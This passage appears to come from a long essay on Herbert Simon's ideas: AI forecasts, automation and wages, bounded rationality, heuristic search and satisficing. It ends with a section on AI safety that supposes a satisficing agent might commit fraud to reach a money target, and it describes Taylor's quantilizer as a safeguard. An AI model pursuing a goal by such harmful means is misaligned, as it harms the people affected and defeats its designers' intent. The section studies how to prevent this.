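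In late 2026 the forecast is closer to true than ever, but still false. METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a set of mostly software tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and METR found it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

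In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models a less tidy test, made up of tasks from its own work. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. These are weaknesses in the kind of ill-structured problems that Simon discussed in 1957. Both tests also cover only work done at a computer, whereas "any work" includes physical jobs such as mending a roof.

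### Who does what

Simon thought people would still have jobs even when machines could do any work. *What have computers to do with management?*, a 1959 RAND paper, had already argued that once the technical problems were solved, the choice between person and computer would depend mainly on economics. Simon developed the point in his second essay of 1960, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which forecast what the firm would look like in 1985.

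The argument uses *comparative advantage*, the principle that each worker should do what they are relatively best at. In Simon's example, a computer is a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation. An hour of computer time can therefore save either 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of stenography. The firm should use the computer for bookkeeping and hire more stenographers, even though the computer is better at both jobs.

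This works only while computer time is scarce. If the firm can buy as many computers as it likes, it will also buy one for dictation once that costs less than a stenographer. The stenographer can then keep the job only by accepting lower pay. Comparative advantage helps predict which jobs people will do, but it doesn't guarantee that those jobs will pay well.

Langlois found that the essay's predictions about work had held up "remarkably well", unlike Simon's forecasts about AI. Simon reasoned that people can cope with an unpredictable environment either by building something flexible enough to handle it or by making the environment simpler, as railway companies did by laying track across rough country. He predicted that machines would take over wherever simplifying was cheap. People would maintain the machines, deal with surprises, design products and organisations, and look after other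 people, and "perhaps more of us will be salesmen". By 2002 these predictions fairly described a service economy.

But the same essay contains the failed forecasts, including one that machines would match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. Simon's predictions about jobs aged well partly because that forecast failed, and people kept an absolute advantage in most of the work he assigned to them. Langlois also expected economics to favour narrow machines, "idiots-savants" that each did one thing well. Instead, a single general-purpose language model can draft letters, write software and prove theorems. Simon's view that eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace than problem-solving has lasted better, since in 2026 AI was settling famous problems in mathematics but people still did the plumbing.

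### Why automation should raise wages

In *The Shape of Automation*, Simon argued that technical progress would raise the average real wage. The economist Joshua Gans reconstructs the argument on the blog Digitopoly, using an economy with a single good that people can either consume or use as capital to make more of it.

1. Making one unit of the good takes *a* hours of labour and *b* units of capital.
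2. An hour of labour costs the wage, *w*. A unit of capital costs 1 + *r*, where *r* is the interest rate, because the firm uses up the unit and pays interest on it.
3. Competition removes any profit, so the cost of a unit equals its price, which is 1. This gives *wa* + (1 + *r*)*b* = 1.
4. Someone invents a method that costs less than 1 at the current wage. Firms that use it make a profit, so they expand and compete for workers.
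5. The interest rate does not change, so the wage has to rise until the profit is gone.

The wage cannot fall, because the old method is still available. At any lower wage, the old method would make a profit too, and firms would use it to hire people until the wage recovered. Some invented figures show how this works:

| Method | Labour, *a* | Capital, *b* | Interest rate | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
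| Original | 0.45 | 0.50 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Saves labour | 0.30 | 0.50 | 10% | 1.50 |
| Saves capital | 0.45 | 0.40 | 10% | 1.24 |
| Replaces labour with capital | 0.20 | 0.60 | 10% | 1.70 |
| The same, with capital scarce | 0.20 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.80 |

The last row shows the exception Simon allowed. If the new method needs so much capital that interest rates rise sharply, lenders take the gain and the wage can fall.

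The fixed interest rate is therefore the most important assumption. It means that savers will supply any amount of capital at the same rate, which is at best true in the long run. In a comment on Gans's post, the economist Ben Moll wrote that he and two colleagues had overturned the result by dropping this assumption. The argument also depends on constant returns, meaning that doubling labour and capital doubles output. If production also needs land or some other resource in limited supply, the owners of that resource may take the gain. If one firm controls the new method, it can keep the profit. In an economy with many goods, the argument also requires that machines not become more expensive relative to what workers buy.

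Even if all this holds, the result covers only the average wage. Simon opened the book by asking what had happened to the horses that machines replaced. He answered that the supply of horses shrank when demand fell, which need not happen with people. But workers whose skills machines copy can still lose while the average rises.

Simon's conclusion depends on a fixed interest rate, so it is least secure for the machines he predicted, which could do any work and would push the rate up. Suppose a fully automatic method needs no labour and 0.80 units of capital. At 10% interest it makes a unit for 0.88, so anyone can borrow, produce and profit without hiring workers. Firms will want more capital until the interest rate reaches 25%, where the method only breaks even. At that rate, firms using the original method can pay a wage of only 0.83.

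### Heilbroner's objection

The economist Robert Heilbroner reviewed the book in March 1966 and thought that Simon's optimism led to absurd conclusions. Simon had predicted an average family income of $28,000, in 1966 dollars, soon after 2000. In a passage quoted in Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), Heilbroner extended the forecast to $56,000 by 2025, $112,000 by 2045 and $224,000 after a century. Long before then, he argued, people would have as much as they wanted, and demand would stop growing. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes his more basic warning that as machines took over more tasks, "human labor itself" would gradually become redundant.

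The New York Review of Books printed Simon's reply in May. He wrote that half a century of rapid technical progress had moved workers out of farming and manufacturing without leaving them unemployed, and that unemployment was below 4% and falling. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have jobs. As for the glut, he trusted people to find "reasonable ways of spending $112,000, or twice that, without vomiting". He thought the world's real problems were still problems of scarcity. He made the same argument against another critic, Ben Seligman, in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*.

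Simon was right that glut was no threat to his generation or the next, though incomes grew much more slowly than he expected. By Census Bureau figures, the average American family had about $77,000 in 2006, or only $12,000 to $14,000 in 1966 prices. His answer on redundancy was weaker. Displaced farm and factory workers had found other jobs because machines could not yet do them, but Simon had predicted that machines would be able to do those jobs by 1980.

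## Search by agents with limited computation

Unlike his forecasts, Simon's account of how any limited agent must work did not depend on how fast machines would improve. He presented the account in lectures at MIT in 1968 and published them the following year as *The Sciences of the Artificial* (third edition, Simon, 1996).

### The ant on the beach

Simon used "artificial" to mean made by people rather than by nature. An artifact has an *inner environment* (its parts and their arrangement) and an *outer environment* (the surroundings it works in). It serves its purpose if the two suit each other. A sundial, for example, is more useful in Phoenix than in Boston, and useless in an Arctic winter.

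An observer can predict what an artifact will do from its goal and surroundings alone, as long as its inner environment can handle the demands on it. A bridge under ordinary traffic behaves as a level surface, and an observer learns how strong its materials are only when it is overloaded. Simon thought the same was true of people. Their decisions show what they want and, when the decisions are hard, also the limits of their memory and calculation.

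Simon's best-known example is an ant walking home across a beach. The ant climbs a small dune at an angle and goes around a pebble, so its path is irregular and hard to describe. Simon argued that the path's complexity comes from the beach, and that an ant with a few simple rules would leave the same track. He argued that people's behaviour also looks complex largely because their environment is.

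This claim is weaker than it sounds, because Simon restricted it to thinking and counted a person's memories as part of the environment. The environment then includes a chess master's knowledge and almost any difference in skill between two people. Only a few limits remain internal to the person. From experiments, Simon estimated that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and need perhaps five to ten seconds to move one into long-term memory. These figures could have turned out otherwise, so the hypothesis still has empirical content.

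The later editions of *The Sciences of the Artificial* added more than they revised. The 1981 edition added chapters on economics, memory and social planning, and the 1996 edition added one on theories of complexity. In the ant chapter, titled *The Psychology of Thinking* in 1981, Simon changed his claim that "a man" is quite simple to one about "human beings" in 1996. He also updated his examples of robots. In 1981 several laboratories were still building machines that could seek a goal, but by 1996 he could cite a vehicle that had steered itself from Washington to San Diego.

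*Models of Environment* (2016) notes that Simon's ant on the beach became a classic example for philosophers who think the mind extends beyond the head. Simon did not go that far, because he wanted a model of the symbols inside the head as well as a description of the environment.

Design is the reverse of prediction, because the designer starts with the goal and has to find an inner environment that meets it. "Something that scratches diamonds" is a goal, but it becomes a design only when someone finds a material hard enough. Designers often have to settle for a solution that only approximately meets the goal.

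### How much search a problem needs

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon also proposed, as a law, that physical symbol systems solve problems by generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until one is a solution. They called this the *heuristic search hypothesis*. Stating a problem requires a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. Chess has a simple test, checkmate, but no person or machine has a generator that produces only winning moves.

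In this hypothesis, Newell and Simon assumed that computing resources are "scarce relative to the complexity of the situations" a system faces. They set aside imaginary machines that could search every branch of an exponentially growing tree at once, because such machines would never have to choose between branches. Any real system has to choose, and they held that its intelligence consists in choosing well what to do next.

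The amount of search therefore does not measure intelligence. Simon illustrated this with the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each of the ten letters stands for a different digit and D is 5.

| Method | Possibilities to try |
|---|---|
| Try every assignment of digits to letters | 3,628,800, or 362,880 given that D is 5 |
| Assign one letter at a time from the right, and stop at any contradiction | 68 |
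| Start with the columns that reveal most | 6 |

The last method begins with D + D, which makes T equal 0 and carries a 1. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O, which is possible only if E is 0 or 9. Since T is already 0, E must be 9. Similar steps settle R, A, L and G, leaving three letters and three digits, which can be matched in six ways. All three methods find the same answer, but this one searches least and makes the most use of arithmetic.

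A solver can reduce its search in this way only if the problem has a pattern. Newell and Simon pointed out that if solutions were scattered at random, no method could do better than any other except by luck.

Sometimes a new description of the problem removes the need to search. One example is the problem of covering a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been cut off, leaving 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But the missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. Newell and Simon admitted that the solver may still have to search for the right description, and that this kind of search was largely unexplored.

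### Brute force in chess

Newell and Simon's main evidence about human experts came from chess. Grandmasters seldom explore more than 100 branches before a move, while the programs of the time might explore a million. The grandmasters looked about as far ahead as the programs but considered far fewer moves at each point. They could do so because they recognised perhaps 50,000 patterns of pieces, each of which suggested what to do. Newell and Simon concluded that brute-force search was an unpromising way to play good chess, although it was possible in theory.

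Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Part of its advantage came from *alpha-beta pruning*, which programmers had used since the late 1950s. The program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes that move worse than one it has already examined. In the best case, this reduces the 10²⁴ lines in Simon's 1955 example to about two trillion, which Deep Blue could have covered in about three hours. Newell and Simon called alpha-beta a heuristic, but it never changes the result of the search, so by their 1957 definition it is closer to an algorithm.

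Deep Blue won by examining billions of positions for each move, though it also had a great deal of hand-tuned chess knowledge and looked further ahead in forcing lines. Newell and Simon were wrong about brute force because computing power became much more plentiful relative to what chess required.

Later programs brought back some of the selectivity that Simon and his colleagues had expected. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested promising moves and evaluated positions, so it examined only about 60,000 positions a second. It beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program that examined about 60 million. But AlphaZero examined several hundred times as many positions in one second as a grandmaster does for a whole move.

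In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a network that chose chess moves without looking ahead, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games. It had learned from about 15 billion evaluations that the chess program Stockfish had made by searching. The network therefore relied on recognition instead of search during the game, but its training depended on a vast amount of search done in advance.

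### Satisficing and the cost of search

Simon's critics could accept that search takes effort and still deny that people satisfice, because that effort would also lead a perfectly rational chooser to stop before seeing all the options. The economist George Stigler built such a theory in 1961, in which shoppers search until the expected saving from one more quote no longer covers the cost of getting it.

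Suppose used cars of the same kind sell for anything between $1,000 and $2,000, with every price equally likely, and each visit to a dealer costs $20. After *n* visits, the lowest price found averages $1,000 + $1,000/(*n* + 1). The sixth visit lowers this average by about $24 and the seventh by about $18, so the shopper should visit six dealers.

Simon had made a similar calculation himself. Simon said in his Nobel lecture that it was in his 1956 paper, but it is in the appendix to the 1955 one, where Simon worked out the best acceptance price for someone selling a house. The rule is to refuse any offer below the price the seller can expect to get by waiting. The seller starts with the last period and works backward. Suppose one offer comes each month, any amount from $10,000 to $20,000 is equally likely, and the house must go by the third month:

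| Month | Lowest offer to accept | Expected price if the house is still unsold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Any | $15,000 |
| 2 | $15,000 | $16,250 |
| 1 | $16,250 | $16,953 |

Like a satisficer, this seller takes the first offer that meets his standard, and he lowers the standard as time passes. But he works out every figure in advance, whereas a satisficer adjusts to the offers that come in.

Simon replied that people generally do not know the costs and probabilities needed for such a calculation. In his Nobel lecture, he said that the theory requires them to estimate the costs and returns of search in a situation already too complex for them. He conceded that in the long run, aspiration levels that rise and fall with experience might lead to the same choices as the optimal rule. That may well be true of a car dealer who makes hundreds of sales, but most people sell only a few houses in their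 lives.

A program faces the same difficulty, because working out when to stop also takes computing time. Hansson and Mayer tried to count that time as part of a solution's quality in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (2013, first presented in 1988). They compared the problem to a general's choice between a colonel who needs three days to produce a brilliant plan and one who can produce a riskier plan in three hours. If time matters enough, the general should choose the second colonel.

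They then showed that no program can guarantee the best result by this measure. To waste no effort, the program would have to examine only the steps of the best solution. But then it could not know that no better solution existed, and checking would take time and make the result worse. This argument rules out a guarantee in each case, but not a program that does best on average. Hansson and Mayer recommended maximising expected utility, using estimates of how each step would turn out.

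Simon accepted optimisation where it was practical. With three colleagues, he designed a rule for setting a factory's production and employment when demand is uncertain. They assumed that all the costs were quadratic, rising with the square of a quantity, which made the best rule easy to compute. The rule was optimal for the simplified factory and, at best, satisfactory for the real one. In his Nobel lecture, Simon described this as one of two ways to satisfice. A planner can find the best solution to a simplified problem or a good enough solution to a more realistic one, and neither approach is always better.

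### The best order when any solution will do

The 1955 paper had no theory of the order in which people examine their options. Twenty years later, Simon and the statistician Joseph Kadane worked out the best order for a searcher who will accept any solution. In *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*, Geiger and Barnett explain the result with Simon and Kadane's example of digging for treasure. Some of several sites contain buried chests. The digger removes one slice of earth at a time, knowing what each slice costs to remove and how likely it is to uncover a chest. The digger stops at the first chest and wants to spend as little as possible on average.

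If the digger can remove the slices in any order, the digger should start with the slice that has the highest ratio of probability to cost, *p*/*c*. With two slices, digging slice 1 first costs *c*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*c*₂ on average, because the digger removes slice 2 only if slice 1 reveals nothing. Digging slice 2 first costs *c*₂ + (1 − *p*₂)*c*₁ on average. The first sum is smaller exactly when *p*₁/*c*₁ is greater than *p*₂/*c*₂.

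In practice, the digger has to remove the upper slices first. Consider these two sites:

| Slice | Cost | Chance of treasure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, top | 10 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Site A, below | 1 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Site B | 5 | 20% | 0.04 |

Only the top of A and site B are available at first, and although B has the better ratio of probability to cost, the digger should treat the two slices at A as a block. Together they cost 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 on average and reveal treasure with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, a ratio of about 0.075. Starting with A costs 11.8 on average, compared with 13.7 for starting with B. Similarly, a program may benefit from proving an unpromising lemma if an easy proof is likely to follow from it.

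*Optimal Detection Search*, a March 1975 report by Kadane and Simon, extended the result to a single object hidden in one of several boxes, where finding one box empty makes the others more likely to hold the object. *Optimal Strategies for a Class of Constrained Sequential Problems* (Kadane and Simon, 1977) added an algorithm that can find every optimal order. Geiger and Barnett later allowed a slice to show that nothing lies beneath it. When several routes lead to the same place, the best order can then depend on what the digger has found so far, so the digger cannot fix it in advance.

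Simon's digger satisfices by accepting any treasure that is good enough, but optimises the search using the figures that Simon had said most choosers lack. The theorem is therefore more useful to a program that can estimate its chances of success from thousands of earlier searches than to someone selling a house.

### What later designers kept

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, moved the optimisation from the agent to its designer. A program has *bounded optimality* if it does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment. In principle, the designer scores every program that the machine can run by its average results, including any losses from thinking too slowly, and picks the best. The program itself does not have to calculate whether more thought is worthwhile.

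In 1995 Russell and Devika Subramanian constructed such programs for a simple class of tasks with deadlines, using a mail-sorting machine as an example. For harder cases they proposed a looser standard, which a program meets if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well as the best program does on the original machine. This standard is a kind of satisficing. The designer still has to know the environment well enough to compare programs, so Simon's objection now applies to the designer.

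The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and the decision scientist Konstantinos Katsikopoulos emphasise the environment more than the limits on computation. In their ecological reading of Simon, a heuristic is rational if it suits its environment, and it can beat an elaborate method even when computation is unlimited. In 2009, for example, Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 ways of choosing investments with simply dividing the money equally. None of the 14 did consistently better across seven datasets, because they had to estimate risks and returns from past prices, and the errors in those estimates offset the benefits of optimising. The researchers calculated that with 25 assets, a standard optimising method would need about 250 years of monthly data to do better than equal division, a requirement that a faster computer would not reduce.

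Researchers have used language models to revive heuristic search in a form close to the original. In 2023 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced Tree of Thoughts, citing Newell, Shaw and Simon as an inspiration. One of their tests was a game in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. GPT-4 proposed first steps and judged whether each could still lead to 24, and a program kept the five best and repeated the process. This solved 74% of the games, compared with 4% when GPT-4 wrote out a single line of reasoning, but it required GPT-4 to write much more text.

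The Chinese company DeepSeek tried tree search while training R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, but gave it up. It found that text has far more possible continuations than chess, and that it was hard to train a model to judge unfinished solutions. It rewarded correct final answers instead. R1 learned to search within one long text, trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting again, without a separate program to keep track of the branches.

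Explicit search is still used where a program can test candidates with little computation. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the system builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of the previous 49. Without such a test, an agent must judge for itself when its work is good enough. The models that Epoch AI tested in November 2026 tended to settle for their first attempt, which suggests that their standards were too low.

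### Satisficing as a safety measure

Simon's chooser satisfices to save computation, and would have less reason to stop early if computation were unlimited. Some AI safety researchers want machines to satisfice even then, because they worry that a powerful agent with an imperfectly specified goal will find extreme ways of achieving it that its designers never intended.

Simon's satisficing rule does not prevent harmful side effects, because a satisficer accepts the first option it finds that meets its standard, whatever else that option causes. A program designed to earn at least $1 million may find fraud first and accept it.

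In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a *quantilizer* instead. It starts with the actions a trusted source, such as a careful person, might take and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by how well they achieve the goal and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. The quantilizer is then at most 100 times as likely as the trusted source to take any given action, so its expected harm is at most 100 times as great. If a careful person had a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance would be at most one in 10,000.
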